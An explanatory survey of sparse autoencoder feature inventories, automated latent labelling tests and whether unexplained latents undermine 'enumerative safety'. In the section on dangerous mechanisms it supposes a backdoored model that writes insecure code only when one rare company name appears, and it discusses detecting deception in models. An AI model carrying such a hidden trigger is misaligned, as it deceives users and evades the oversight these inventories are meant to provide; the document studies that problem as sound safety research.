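# Whether unexplained dictionary latents undermine claims that a feature inventory is complete

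## Feature inventories, enumerative safety and the unexplained remainder

A feature inventory is a list of the properties that a language model represents internally while it processes text, for example that a passage is in French or that a number is a year. Since about 2023, researchers have made these lists with sparse autoencoders, also known as dictionaries. A sparse autoencoder is a small second network that takes in the model's internal activity and rebuilds it using only a few of its many thousands of units, called latents. Automated tools then label each latent with a short plain-language description of when it is active or what it does.

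The unexplained remainder of a feature inventory consists of latents with no label that passes a test and model activity that does not appear in any latent. For many purposes, this remainder does little harm. A researcher who wants the latents for French, for example, can find them without knowing what the rest do. But an inventory can show that a model contains nothing dangerous only if it leaves out nothing relevant, and researchers disagree about whether the remainder prevents inventories from showing this.

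### Tokens, vectors and superposition

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, or list of numbers. In Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, each vector has 4,096 numbers and passes through 32 layers. In each layer, an attention block brings in information from other tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) transforms each token's vector on its own. Both add their results to a running total called the residual stream, which carries information from earlier layers to later ones. A layer's activity on a token is the token's vector at that layer.

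Interpretability researchers hope to break this vector into features, the properties that the model represents. The usual hypothesis is that each feature has its own direction, and the vector is a sum of these directions, each multiplied by how strongly its feature is present. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) showed that a network can store more features than the vector has coordinates, so an inventory may need more than one entry per coordinate. They trained very small networks to store five features in two dimensions and varied how often each feature occurred. When the features were always present, the network stored only the two most important. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four of them as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, with their directions arranged as a pentagon.

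In superposition, a network stores more features than it has dimensions, which causes interference between them. When five features form a pentagon in two dimensions, neighbouring directions lie 72 degrees apart, so a feature active at strength 1 also registers at about 0.31 (the cosine of 72 degrees) on each neighbour, and the network has to filter that out. Interference does little harm when features rarely occur together. A space of *n* dimensions holds only *n* perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular ones grows exponentially with *n*, so large models have room for far more features.

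Superposition makes it hard to know when an inventory is complete because, as Elhage and colleagues pointed out, there is no longer an easy way to tell how many feature directions a trained model has. They also declined to define a feature as something people can understand, because a model might discover a real structure, say in protein chemistry, that nobody yet has a concept for. So a latent without a label may still match a genuine feature.

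### How a sparse autoencoder works

Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, give the standard form. For an activity vector **x** with *n* numbers, an encoder computes *M* latent activations, where *M* is much larger than *n*, and a decoder turns them back into an approximation of **x**:

$$\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x}) = \sigma(\mathbf{W}_{enc}\,\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{b}_{enc})$$

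$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{W}_{dec}\,\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x}) + \mathbf{b}_{dec}$$

Each row of the encoder matrix is the direction that one latent reads, and each column of the decoder matrix is the direction that it writes. The function σ sets most activations to zero. In the version that Lieberum and colleagues use, each latent has its own positive threshold, and σ leaves values above it unchanged and sets values below it to zero. They call the learned direction a "latent" and reserve "feature" for the property in the model, because these equations don't guarantee that the two coincide.

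Training adjusts the matrices, biases and thresholds to minimise

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert \mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert \mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x}) \rVert_0$$

The first term is the squared size of the reconstruction error, **x** minus **x̂**, which is the part of **x** that the decoder fails to rebuild. The second term adds a penalty of λ for each active latent. The average number of active latents per token is called L0, the usual measure of sparsity. Some dictionaries drop the penalty and keep only the *k* largest activations on each token, which fixes L0 at *k*.

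An invented example shows how reconstruction error can arise. The activity vector is (3, 2, 0.5), and the dictionary has four latents that read and write the directions (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0), (0, 0, 1) and (−0.6, 0, −0.8), with all biases zero and all thresholds at 1. The encoder's raw values are 3, 2, 0.5 and −2.2. Only 3 and 2 exceed the threshold, so two latents are active and the decoder returns (3, 2, 0). The error is (0, 0, 0.5), and its squared length is 0.25, about 2% of the original vector's squared length.

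This dictionary contains a latent for the missing direction. If λ is 0.3, activating that latent would remove an error of 0.25 but add a penalty of 0.3, so the training loss on vectors like this one is lower when the latent stays inactive. A dictionary with no latent along (0, 0, 1) would produce exactly the same error on this vector. An observer therefore cannot tell from the error alone whether the dictionary lacks a latent for the feature or has one that did not activate.

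The size of a dictionary's error does not determine how much the error matters. Researchers measure size as the fraction of variance unexplained, which is the dictionary's squared error divided by the squared error of always guessing the average vector. To measure the effect, they substitute the rebuilt vector for the original inside the model and check how much worse the model predicts text. Lieberum and colleagues found that dictionaries for the residual stream worsened prediction more than dictionaries for the attention and MLP outputs, although the unexplained fractions were roughly comparable. They conjecture that this is because all later layers depend on the residual stream, so even a small error there can have a large effect.

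### The open dictionary suites

Most of the evidence on the remainder comes from dictionary suites, published sets of sparse autoencoders that cover every layer of a model. *Gemma Scope*, from Google DeepMind, covers the attention output, MLP output and residual stream in all 26 layers of Gemma 2 2B and all 42 layers of Gemma 2 9B. It also includes a few layers of the 27B model. A dictionary's width, or number of latents, ranges from about 16,000 to about a million, though the widest dictionaries exist only for three layers of each of the two smaller models. The main release has more than 400 dictionaries with over 30 million latents in total, and took more than a fifth of the compute used to train GPT-3.

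He, Shu and colleagues (2024) did the same for Llama-3.1-8B in *Llama Scope*. They trained dictionaries at four positions in each of the 32 layers, at widths of 32,000 and 128,000. That makes 256 dictionaries, which multiplies out to about 21 million latents. The dictionaries at one of the four positions are transcoders, which predict an MLP's output from its input instead of rebuilding a single vector. The target L0 was 50, so about one latent in 650 is active on a typical token in the narrower dictionaries.

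These totals combine dictionaries of different widths for the same site and dictionaries for neighbouring layers that carry much the same information, so they are not counts of distinct features. Lieberum and colleagues note that many of their 30 million probably overlap.

Google DeepMind (2025) announced a successor to Gemma Scope in December 2025. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) covers five sizes of Gemma 3, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, with dictionaries of 16,000 and 256,000 latents at every layer and up to a million at four selected layers of each model. The new suite adds dictionaries that span several layers at once. Its training method also includes a penalty that, at an aggressive setting, removes every dense latent, meaning one active on more than 10% of tokens. The original suite is still available on Google's *Gemma Scope* page for people who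 work with Gemma 2.

*Qwen-Scope* (2026), by the team that builds the Qwen models, describes dictionaries for every layer of seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models. The dictionaries cover only the residual stream, have between 32,000 and 128,000 latents each, and keep 50 or 100 active per token. The release presents them mainly as tools for steering models, choosing benchmarks and improving training, none of which requires a complete feature inventory.

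### Enumerative safety

The hope that a list of features could support a safety claim goes back to Elhage and colleagues, who wanted a way to be confident that a model will never deliberately deceive or manipulate people. They wrote that nobody knew how to show this, but that being able to identify and enumerate all of a model's features looked like a promising tool. Their paper's contributions note credits Nelson Elhage with seeing the potential importance of "enumerative safety", and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, with articulating it further.

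To show that a model has no dangerous feature, a researcher has to account for every feature, because a single unexamined one can make the claim false. Gaps in the inventory don't matter for showing that a model has a feature for deception, which takes only one example. This is why Elhage and colleagues asked for "a universal quantifier over the fundamental units of neural network computation". They also hoped that enumeration would catch dangers nobody had thought to look for, which a targeted search will tend to miss.

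*Interpretability Dreams* (Olah, 2023), an informal note, explained why ordinary testing cannot establish that "a model will never lie". Machine learning normally deals in average performance over some range of inputs, whereas this claim concerns the worst case, including inputs unlike any that testers have tried. A complete set of features might let researchers cover all of a model's behaviour by enumerating over those features. Olah called the idea vague and highly speculative.

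Even a complete list of features would not be enough to settle whether a model is safe. Elhage and colleagues noted in a footnote that the absence of a "deceptive behavior" feature is not quite what they wanted to show, because any model that represents the world will also represent bad behaviour. A model that can follow a spy novel, for example, needs some representation of lying. They suggested a subtler claim, that no feature for deceptive behaviour takes part in certain circuits, where a circuit is a set of features and the weights that connect them into a computation. Establishing this requires knowing how features connect as well as what they are.

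The enumeration strategy also assumes that features are the right units to list. The essay *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* traces the strategy to these two texts and argues that it implies a strong version of the feature hypothesis, which the essay considers probably false. If some of a model's computation does not consist of features, even a perfect list of features could leave that computation out.

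### Three claims of completeness

People who call an inventory complete may mean any of three things, and the remainder bears on each of them differently.

The labelling claim is that every latent in the dictionary has a label that passes a stated test. In a common test, a second model gets the label and has to pick out the passages on which the latent is active. The claim concerns only the dictionary, so a dictionary of ten well-labelled latents would satisfy it while describing almost nothing of the model.

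The coverage claim is that each feature in the model's activity has a latent that captures it. This claim compares the dictionary with the model, so labels do not matter. McDougall and colleagues take it as known that sparse autoencoders completely miss some features that wider ones capture, and they list as an open problem how much is missed and how much that matters. A dictionary also gives little support for a coverage claim about activity left out of its training data. *Gemma Scope* and *Llama Scope* leave out the activity on the markers that begin and end a text, and *Qwen-Scope* filters out activity vectors of extreme length, which occur most often on the first token in two of its models.

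The mechanism claim is that the inventory leaves out no mechanism that matters for safety. It is the strongest claim, and the one enumerative safety needs. A mechanism is a computation that runs through several features and often several layers, so each part might have a harmless label while the whole does something harmful. McDougall and colleagues describe a related difficulty, which was one of their reasons for training dictionaries across layers. A single feature can be spread over several layers, and separate dictionaries for each layer then give an incomplete picture of it.

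In one respect, the mechanism claim requires less than full coverage. A missing feature for cricket scores would refute the coverage claim but not the mechanism claim. However, to rely on this difference, a researcher needs some reason to believe that whatever is missing is similarly irrelevant to the mechanism, and most of the dispute about the remainder is over whether anyone has such a reason.

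| | Labelling claim | Coverage claim | Mechanism claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlabelled latents | A single one refutes it | No direct threat, since a latent can capture a feature that nobody can describe | A threat if the latent takes part in a dangerous computation |
| Reconstruction error | No threat, since the error contains no latents | A threat so far as the error contains features | A threat if later layers use what the error contains in a dangerous computation |

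Researchers can study an unlabelled latent by recording when it is active, or by switching it off and observing what changes. Reconstruction error is not divided into units that can be studied this way, and part of it may not consist of features at all. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) starts from an earlier finding that error shrinks as dictionaries widen, but towards a constant level above zero. The researchers who found this speculated that the constant part has a denser structure than latents can capture, perhaps something like random noise. Noise alone would not undermine the coverage claim, but if the constant part contains computation that the model relies on, wider dictionaries alone may never add that computation to the inventory.

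Four positions on the remainder run through the literature. They are compatible in part, and a researcher may hold more than one.

- The remainder defeats any claim that an inventory is complete enough to show safety, because a dangerous mechanism could lie in the part that nobody has described or captured.
- Unlabelled latents mostly carry structural signals, such as a token's position, its part of speech or the model's confidence, and so give little cause for alarm.
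- Much of the remainder comes from the dictionary's width, sparsity penalty and training run, and is therefore weak evidence about what the model contains.
- Safety work does not need a complete inventory, because a partial one can already help people to find, monitor and change particular behaviours.

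## How much of a dictionary goes unexplained, and how that is measured

The number of unlabelled latents in a dictionary depends on the test, the pass mark, the text researchers search for activity, and the models that write and judge the labels. In one dictionary of about 16,000 latents, raising the pass mark from 0.59 to 0.79 increases the unlabelled share from a quarter to three quarters.

### How automated labelling works

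Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, describe an open-source pipeline for labelling latents and testing the labels, which several later projects have adapted. They first ran 10 million tokens of web text through a model and recorded where each latent was active. For each latent, they picked 40 passages of 32 tokens in which it was active, marked the active tokens, and gave the passages to a second language model, the explainer, which wrote a short description of what the marked tokens had in common. A judge model was then given this label and other passages, and predicted where the latent would be active. In most of their experiments, Llama 3.1 70B Instruct served as both explainer and judge.

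One latent, for example, was active on phrases such as "forced to retreat" and "quickly circle back". The explainer labeled it as words for movement or change, often a return or reversal. The judge then had to decide from that label whether the latent was active in a sentence about the term "regression" (it was) and in one about frozen pizzas (it was not).

### Testing a label against the text

In detection, the judge receives the label and several whole passages, and decides whether the latent is active anywhere in each one. Paulo and colleagues used 100 passages in which the latent was active, ten from each tenth of its range of strengths, and 100 in which it was not. The score is the share of correct answers, so guessing gives about 0.5.

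A poor description can still get a fairly good detection score. Suppose the judge accepts 60 of the 100 active passages and wrongly accepts 10 of the 100 inactive ones. The score is 150 out of 200, or 0.75, although the description misses 40% of the active passages. The false alarms would also matter far more in ordinary text than in the test. If the latent is active in one passage in 1,000, then out of 100,000 passages the judge would rightly accept 60 and wrongly accept 9,990.

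Fuzzing tests a label on individual tokens. The judge sees passages with some tokens marked and decides whether the marks match the label. Simulation is older and more demanding. The judge predicts how strongly the latent activates on every token, and the score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations.

A latent can pass one of these tests and fail another. Paulo and colleagues describe a latent in Gemma 2 9B whose label is about verbs that link a subject to further information. It scored 0.90 on fuzzing, because the judge could match a marked "is" to the label. It scored only 0.43 on detection, because many sentences contain such verbs and the label did not specify which of them activated the latent. Another latent, for web addresses that contain a query, scored 0.97 on fuzzing but 0.19 on simulation, which required the judge to identify which parts of the address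 were active. Across 800 labels, the rank correlation between detection and simulation was 0.44. Fuzzing agreed best with human ratings of the labels, at 0.69, compared with 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection.

Cost also influences which test researchers use. At the prices Paulo and colleagues assumed, scoring 100,000 latents with a Llama judge would cost $588 by detection, $676 by fuzzing, or $18,700 by simulating one token at a time. At those prices, testing all 30 million latents in *Gemma Scope* once would cost about $180,000 by detection and $5.6 million by simulation.

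### Testing a label against the model's output

Detection, fuzzing and simulation all compare a label with the text on which a latent is active. Some latents are easier to describe by their effect on what the model writes next. Paulo and colleagues found one in layer 32 of Gemma 2 9B that pushes the model towards words about reputation. It is active where such words are likely to follow, but those places have no simple feature in common, and its detection score was only 0.6.

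Latents whose activation is hard to explain could become more common in more capable models. One proposed reason is that, to describe when a latent is active, the explainer has to approximate all the computation that leads up to it, which may be very hard to put in a phrase. The latent's effect on the output may still be simple.

Intervention scoring tests labels of this kind. The researchers take passages in which the latent is active and cut each one off at the first active token. The model continues each passage twice, once normally and once with extra activity added along the latent's direction. A judge then estimates how likely the label is as a description of each continuation. For a label *z*, the score is the average gain from the intervention:

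$$S = \mathbb{E}\big[\log p(z \mid \text{altered text}) - \log p(z \mid \text{normal text})\big]$$

A strong enough intervention would make any latent look meaningful, because the model would write the same few words every time. Paulo and colleagues therefore adjusted the intervention on each latent until it changed the model's next-token predictions by a set amount, and compared scores only when that amount was the same. They also gave the explainer the tokens whose probability rose most under the intervention, rather than passages with active tokens.

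In layer 32, latents with low fuzzing scores tended to have slightly higher intervention scores, so many latents that the context tests would leave unlabelled had a describable effect on the output. Labels for a trained dictionary also scored higher than shuffled labels or labels for a random dictionary, so plausible wording does not fully explain the scores. But intervention scores were low throughout the early layers, and Paulo and colleagues do not count the latents that intervention scoring recovers. Their results show that context tests overstate the unlabelled share in late layers, but not by how much.

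Other evidence also suggests that context scores are a weak guide to what latents do. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, trained 90 dictionaries for three language models. They scored each dictionary on how well its labels predicted its latents' activity and how well those latents steered the model's writing towards the labelled concept. The rank correlation (Kendall's tau) was about 0.30, so in roughly 65% of pairs, the dictionary with the better labels also steered better. When they kept only the latents with the largest effect on next-token predictions, the association disappeared. The study compared whole dictionaries, so its results don't show whether any particular well-labelled latent does what its label suggests.

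### Measured scores and the pass mark

Paulo and colleagues published detection scores for several dictionaries. The two for Gemma 2 9B appear to come from *Gemma Scope*. The researchers do not name the suite, but it covers the same model, and its training data also leaves out the opening marker. They trained their own dictionaries for Llama-3.1-8B, and these are wider than those of *Llama Scope*, so the Llama scores are only a rough guide to that suite.

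Each column of the table gives the pass mark at which the stated share of labels would fail.

| Labels for | 25% fail | 50% fail | 75% fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, 16,000 latents | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0.79 |
| Gemma 2 9B, 131,000 latents | 0.63 | 0.74 | 0.85 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, 262,000 latents (residual stream) | 0.68 | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, 262,000 latents (MLP) | 0.64 | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| An untrained dictionary | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.59 |
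| Random labels | 0.45 | 0.51 | 0.58 |

Trained dictionaries score much higher than untrained ones, so most of their latents follow some pattern that a short phrase can partly describe. But no gap in the scores separates labelled latents from unlabelled ones. In the narrower Gemma dictionary, raising the pass mark from 0.59 to 0.79 would increase the number of unlabelled latents from about 4,100 to about 12,300. For the Llama residual stream, raising it from 0.83 to 0.85 increases the unlabelled share from half to three quarters.

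A low pass mark also lets through some worthless labels. About a quarter of random labels scored 0.58 or more. If a third of the labels for the narrower Gemma dictionary were no better than random, and all the others were good enough to pass at 0.59, roughly three quarters of the bad third would fail, or about a quarter of all the labels. This matches the failure rate in the table, so a third of these labels could be worthless even though only a quarter fail.

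The measured share of unexplained latents depends on the form of the pass mark as well as its level. Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders*, studied latents in an open model that predicts protein structure. Their test, intruder detection, uses no labels. The judge sees four stretches of protein on which a latent is active and one on which a different latent is active, and must pick the odd one out. Guessing gives an accuracy of 0.20. Of 141 latents, 17 reached the researchers' pass mark of 0.5, while 61 met the weaker criterion of doing significantly better than chance. The same judge's answers therefore put the share of latents without a recognisable pattern at 88% or 57%, depending on the criterion.

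The 2026 suites have done little to narrow this range. In *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) present dictionaries for three instruction-following Qwen3 models. They measured how well the dictionaries reconstruct the models' activations, and they used one latent in each of two models to increase refusals. They list automated labelling as future work, so "interpretable" in their title is not based on label scores.

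### When the tool is at fault

A latent may fail a test because of a fault in the pipeline. Jedryszek and Crook found an extreme case in August 2026. They tested 20 latents that they already knew matched particular amino acids, the building blocks of proteins. Their judge, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored 0.17, no better than chance. They had limited its answers to 16 tokens, and the program that read the answers expected a bare number. When they raised the limit to 512 tokens, the judge scored 0.97 on the same latents.

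The fault did not affect Claude Opus 4.8, which scored 0.86 under the 16-token limit because it tended to answer with just the number. A researcher who used only Opus might therefore never have noticed the problem. Sonnet's scores alone might have led them to conclude that the dictionary was uninterpretable. Jedryszek and Crook put together the known-good latents only because an early trial had given every latent a suspiciously similar score near chance. Few dictionaries for language models have such an obvious set of controls, because nobody has a list of the features that a language model should contain.

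The repaired test mostly measured whether a latent was active on only one type of amino acid. A simple rule based only on which amino acids were highlighted scored slightly higher than the judge, at 0.363 to 0.343, and passed 16 of the 17 latents that the judge had passed. A latent for zinc-binding sites failed with a score of 0.42, even though its activations on the two amino acids that bind zinc were at known zinc sites about six times as often as expected by chance.

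Passing the intruder test did not guarantee a correct label either. Jedryszek and Crook had a model describe the 17 passing latents separately, then checked the descriptions against protein databases. Every claim about the type of amino acid matched, but only 11 of the 16 testable claims about its surroundings did.

In language models, whether a latent gets a label can depend on the choice of text alone, because a latent that is never active leaves nothing to describe. In the wider Gemma dictionary, which has 131,000 latents, 15% (about 20,000) were never active in the 10 million tokens that Paulo and colleagues used, and 30% were active no more than 200 times. In a collection closer to the dictionary's training data, only 1% (about 1,300) were never active. On the original text, the share that were never active fell from 15% to 5% when the researchers used passages of 1,024 tokens instead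 of 256.

Which examples the explainer is given can have as large an effect. Many pipelines use the passages on which a latent is most strongly active, and these tend to produce narrow labels. For one latent, the strongest examples produced a label about buffers that separate or protect things, with a detection score of 0.74. A sample from the latent's whole activation range showed that it was also active on "buff" and on the name Buffy, and the resulting label scored 0.93. For another latent, the wider sample produced a vague label about prepositions and articles that scored 0.54, while the strongest examples produced a label about food and leftovers that scored 0.89. With a pass mark of 0.8, each latent would be labelled under one procedure and unlabelled under the other.

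Paulo and colleagues also expect their 32-token windows to miss latents that depend on longer text, which they left for later work. A latent that tracks the progress of an argument over several pages could go unexplained for this reason alone.

Using a better explainer does not seem to improve labels much. On 100 latents, labels written by people had a median detection score of 0.74, the same as labels by Llama 70B and close to the 0.75 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This suggests that the examples, the test or the latents themselves limit the scores, rather than the explainer's skill. The format of the labels can still make a difference. Boggust, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Regexes*, compared three ways of writing labels for the same latents, some of which came from *Gemma Scope*. In one, the explainer used a small formal language that distinguishes exact strings, forms of a word and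 categories of meaning. On several tests, these labels scored higher than labels from an older method, in which the explainer reads lists of tokens with their activation values.

Boggust and colleagues also point out that the common tests are lenient towards labels that are too broad. A narrow label scores badly on detection because the judge misses active passages, but a slightly broad one can score well. Paulo and colleagues note that most inactive passages come from unrelated text, so a label such as "medical terms" may pass even if the latent is active only on the names of heart drugs. A stricter test would use passages that activate similar latents, and a significant fraction of existing labels cannot be used to tell similar latents apart.

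One remedy is to reverse the test: a model writes new passages that fit the label, and researchers check whether the latent is active on them. Labels that are too broad do badly because many of the new passages fall outside the latent's range. Using this test together with detection would catch errors in both directions and would probably raise the share of latents left unlabelled.

### Forced labels and abstentions

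In Paulo and colleagues' pipeline, the explainer must end every answer with a description, and the researchers expect latents with no simple pattern to score poorly. A description alone is therefore no evidence that anyone understands the latent, and a website that shows descriptions without scores can make a dictionary look fully labelled.

Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SAE Interprets MoE*, let the explainer decline to label a latent. They trained dictionaries of about a million latents at three layers of a Qwen3 model. For each latent, they gave the explainer, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, ten passages (the five that activate it most strongly and five chosen at random) and the tokens that the latent makes more or less likely. The prompt states that "Forced labels are worse than honest abstention" and requires GPT-5.5 to rate its confidence as high, medium or low, and to answer "Uninterpretable"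 if the evidence shows no consistent pattern.

Letting the explainer abstain avoids some misleading labels, but an abstention means only that one model found no clear pattern in the ten passages it was given. Another model might find a real pattern in the same passages or produce a spurious one. Zhuo and colleagues report neither how often the explainer abstained nor how well the remaining labels predict activity on new passages, so their work does not show what share of latents went unlabelled. Leaving abstentions out of the average score can also make a dictionary look better explained than it is, because the remaining latents are easier to describe. A full account would give the number of abstentions and test every other label on unseen text.

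### Counting latents or counting activity

Even with a perfect test, the share of latents with labels can misrepresent how much activity people can describe. In a March 2025 post, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind pointed out that the usual average gives every latent the same weight, however often it is active. They recommended also publishing an average weighted by frequency. In the same post, they reported disappointing results from using dictionaries to detect harmful requests.

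Let *s* be 1 for a labelled latent and 0 for an unlabelled one, let *p* be the fraction of tokens on which the latent is active, and let *M* be the number of latents. The two measures are

$$\text{share by count} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i} s_i \qquad\qquad \text{share by activity} = \frac{\sum_{i} p_i s_i}{\sum_{i} p_i}$$

The sum of all the frequencies is the average number of latents active on a token, which is L0.

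Suppose a hypothetical dictionary has 16,384 latents and an L0 of 70. All but 164 latents have labels that pass the test, and each of those 164 is active on 20% of tokens. On an average token, 164 × 0.2 = 32.8 of the 70 active latents therefore have no passing label. The other 37.2 come from the remaining 16,220 latents.

| | Number of latents | Average share of tokens on which each is active | Active per token | Share by count | Share by activity |
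|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled | 16,220 | 0.23% | 37.2 | 99% | 53% |
| Unlabelled | 164 | 20% | 32.8 | 1% | 47% |

Labels cover 99% of the latents in the inventory, but only about 53% of the latents active on a typical token. Both figures would be 99% if the 164 unlabelled latents were no more active than the average latent.

Smith and colleagues illustrate the problem with a more extreme dictionary, in which a few latents rebuild nearly all of the model's activity and each of the many others responds to one particular pair of adjacent tokens. The token-pair latents are easy to label, so the ordinary average would be excellent even though nobody could describe the few latents that rebuild nearly all of the activity.

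Real dictionaries show a milder version of this pattern. Smith and colleagues trained dictionaries of 131,000 latents on one layer of Gemma 2 9B, using several designs and levels of sparsity. At every sparsity level, the more often latents were active, the worse their labels scored. Unweighted average scores showed no clear trend across dictionaries, but averages weighted by how often each latent was active generally fell as L0 rose, except in some dictionaries at high L0.

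A higher activity-weighted share does not always mean a better explanation. Smith and colleagues changed the training penalty so that few latents were active on more than about 10% of tokens, and the weighted scores tended to improve. But they warned that the change might just split each frequent latent into several rarer ones that are equally hard to interpret. They also left open whether the frequent latents carry meaningful information that nobody has managed to describe.

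Weighting by activity has another drawback for safety claims, because it gives almost no weight to rare latents. In the invented dictionary, a latent active on one token in a million would account for about one part in 70 million of the activity. Labels could cover 99.99% of the activity and still leave out thousands of latents this rare.

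## The case that the remainder defeats a claim of completeness

The argument against relying on an incomplete inventory for safety has four premises:

1. Enumerative safety asserts that the model contains no dangerous feature.
2. The assertion fails if the inventory misses even one dangerous feature.
3. The remainder is large, and researchers have examined little of it.
4. Nothing known limits what the remainder holds.

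If all four premises are true, an inventory with a remainder cannot establish that a model is safe. The model may still be safe, since the argument only concerns what the inventory can show.

### What enumerative safety asserts

*Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) describes enumerative safety as an "ambitious dream" whose goal is to guarantee that the model will not behave dangerously. The first premise summarizes this aim fairly, but taken literally it describes a claim already known to be false of at least one model. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three dictionaries on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. They found latents for deception, power-seeking, security flaws in code and making biological weapons.

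This did not surprise them because, as Elhage and colleagues had noted, any model of the world also represents bad behaviour. They said the more interesting question is when such features activate. The premise is therefore more plausible as the mechanism claim, with "mechanism" in place of "feature".

That change makes the claim harder to support even without a remainder, so the remainder is only one of the obstacles to enumerative safety. *A Problem to Solve Before Building a Deception Detector* points out that deception is a matter of beliefs and intentions, whereas interpretability tools find circuits and directions. How the two relate is an open problem, and the post predicts that even much better interpretability would not produce a reliable deception detector.

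### Whether one omission is enough

The second premise is true of any claim that something is entirely absent, such as the claim that a model has no dangerous features. But an omission from the inventory makes that claim false only if the missing feature is dangerous. If nobody knows what is missing, the claim is merely unsupported.

One objection is that a dangerous mechanism would have many parts. A model that deceives its users has to represent what they believe and what it is leading them to believe, and the inventory would probably include features this common. An inventory that missed one part might therefore still reveal enough of the mechanism to raise concern.

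The common parts of a dangerous mechanism also have harmless uses. Suppose a model writes secure code except when the name of one small company appears in the request. The inventory might well include a latent for insecure code, which the model also needs for finding bugs. Only the link to the company's name distinguishes the dangerous mechanism from ordinary knowledge of bugs, and that name might occur once in 50 million tokens. An inventory could therefore list every common part of this mechanism and give no reason for concern.

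### How coverage depends on frequency

The best-known evidence that the remainder is large comes from Templeton and colleagues' study of completeness. They gave Claude 3 Sonnet a short prompt that named a concept, such as "The physicist Richard Feynman", and recorded the five latents most active on the last token. Sonnet then wrote a label for each latent, and a person judged whether any label was specific to the concept. A label about mid-20th-century physicists "such as Richard Feynman" was too general, but one that said "especially Richard Feynman" was just specific enough.

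When asked, Sonnet could list all the London boroughs and name tens of streets in many of them. Yet when the researchers searched their largest dictionary, with about 34 million latents, they found latents for only about 60% of the boroughs.

They then took between 100 and 200 concepts from each of four categories (chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables) and compared how often each concept appeared in text with whether the dictionaries had a latent for it. Common concepts nearly always had a latent and very rare ones did not. A concept had an even chance of having a latent when its frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of live latents, which are those active at least once in a sample of 10 million tokens. The last two columns of the table follow from their figures.

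| Latents in dictionary | Never active in the sample | Live latents | Concept has an even chance of a latent if it occurs about once in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 million | 2% | 1.0 million | 1.0 million tokens |
| 4.2 million | 35% | 2.7 million | 2.7 million tokens |
| 33.6 million | 65% | 12 million | 12 million tokens |

The training loss helps to explain this pattern. Suppose a feature is active on a fraction *p* of tokens with strength *a*, and the penalty for each active latent is λ. Giving the feature its own latent lowers the average loss by about *p*(*a*² − *λ*). If features are similar in strength, representing the most frequent ones lowers the loss most, so a dictionary with *M* latents will tend to contain the *M* most frequent features. In many kinds of data, the *n*th most common item is about 1/*n* as frequent as the most common one, a regularity known as Zipf's law. If features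 follow this law, the rarest feature in the dictionary would have a frequency roughly proportional to 1/*M*. Templeton and colleagues suggest a link to Zipf's law but present it as speculation.

By the rule in "Scaling Monosemanticity", finding a latent for a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens would take about a billion live latents, 83 times as many as in the paper's largest dictionary. The paper also suggests that the training data would have to grow in proportion to the number of latents. Training compute rises with the number of latents multiplied by the number of training steps, so it would increase by a factor of about 83 × 83, or roughly 7,000. The researchers thought it quite likely that they were "orders of magnitude short" of all the features, and that finding them all, in every layer, would take much more compute than training the model itself.

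A concept without its own latent may still be represented by a combination of latents. Templeton and colleagues give the example of "large non-capital city" and "in New York state", which together specify New York City. The 40% of boroughs without their own latents may therefore overstate how much information the dictionary lacks. This possibility supports the coverage claim more than it supports enumerative safety, since a person reading the labels one at a time would see two harmless entries and no sign of what they mean together.

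The study also could not determine whether the pattern depends on how often a concept appears in the dictionaries' training text or in Sonnet's own, because the two were very similar. If the dictionaries' text is what matters, researchers could find more features related to weapons or fraud by adding text about those subjects. That would help with dangers people have already thought of, but enumeration was also supposed to find dangers no one had anticipated.

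### Olah's "dark matter"

Two months later, in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), a set of notes meant to be read like remarks at a lab meeting, Olah drew a more pessimistic conclusion from the same dictionaries. The largest had latents for some of San Francisco's neighbourhoods, but Claude had also learned about small coffee shops and street intersections there. Olah reasoned that each neighbourhood must have at least a hundred such places, which suggests at least a hundred times as many features as the dictionary contained. Features for memorised passages of text could be rarer still.

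Olah suggested that rare features might be the vast majority, and that without a significant breakthrough it might be "effectively impossible" to resolve those below some frequency. He called these rare features a kind of dark matter, like the matter astronomers know only through its influence. Engels and colleagues use the phrase for reconstruction error instead. A rare feature can be missing from the inventory because it is in the reconstruction error or because several broader latents have absorbed it.

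The estimate assumes that a model has a separate feature for each thing it has learned about. If Claude represents a coffee shop by combining features for a street, a type of business and a few letters of its name, the number of features could be much smaller than the number of things it has learned about. Olah's argument therefore makes it plausible that many features are missing, but doesn't show that they are.

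### What researchers have found since 2024

Later estimates of the total have been no lower. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), Amodei wrote that even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts, compared with the "over 30 million" features found in Claude 3 Sonnet. The 30 million figure seems to include every latent in the largest dictionary, even the 65% that were never active in the sample. Without those, the features found would be closer to 1% of a billion than 3%.

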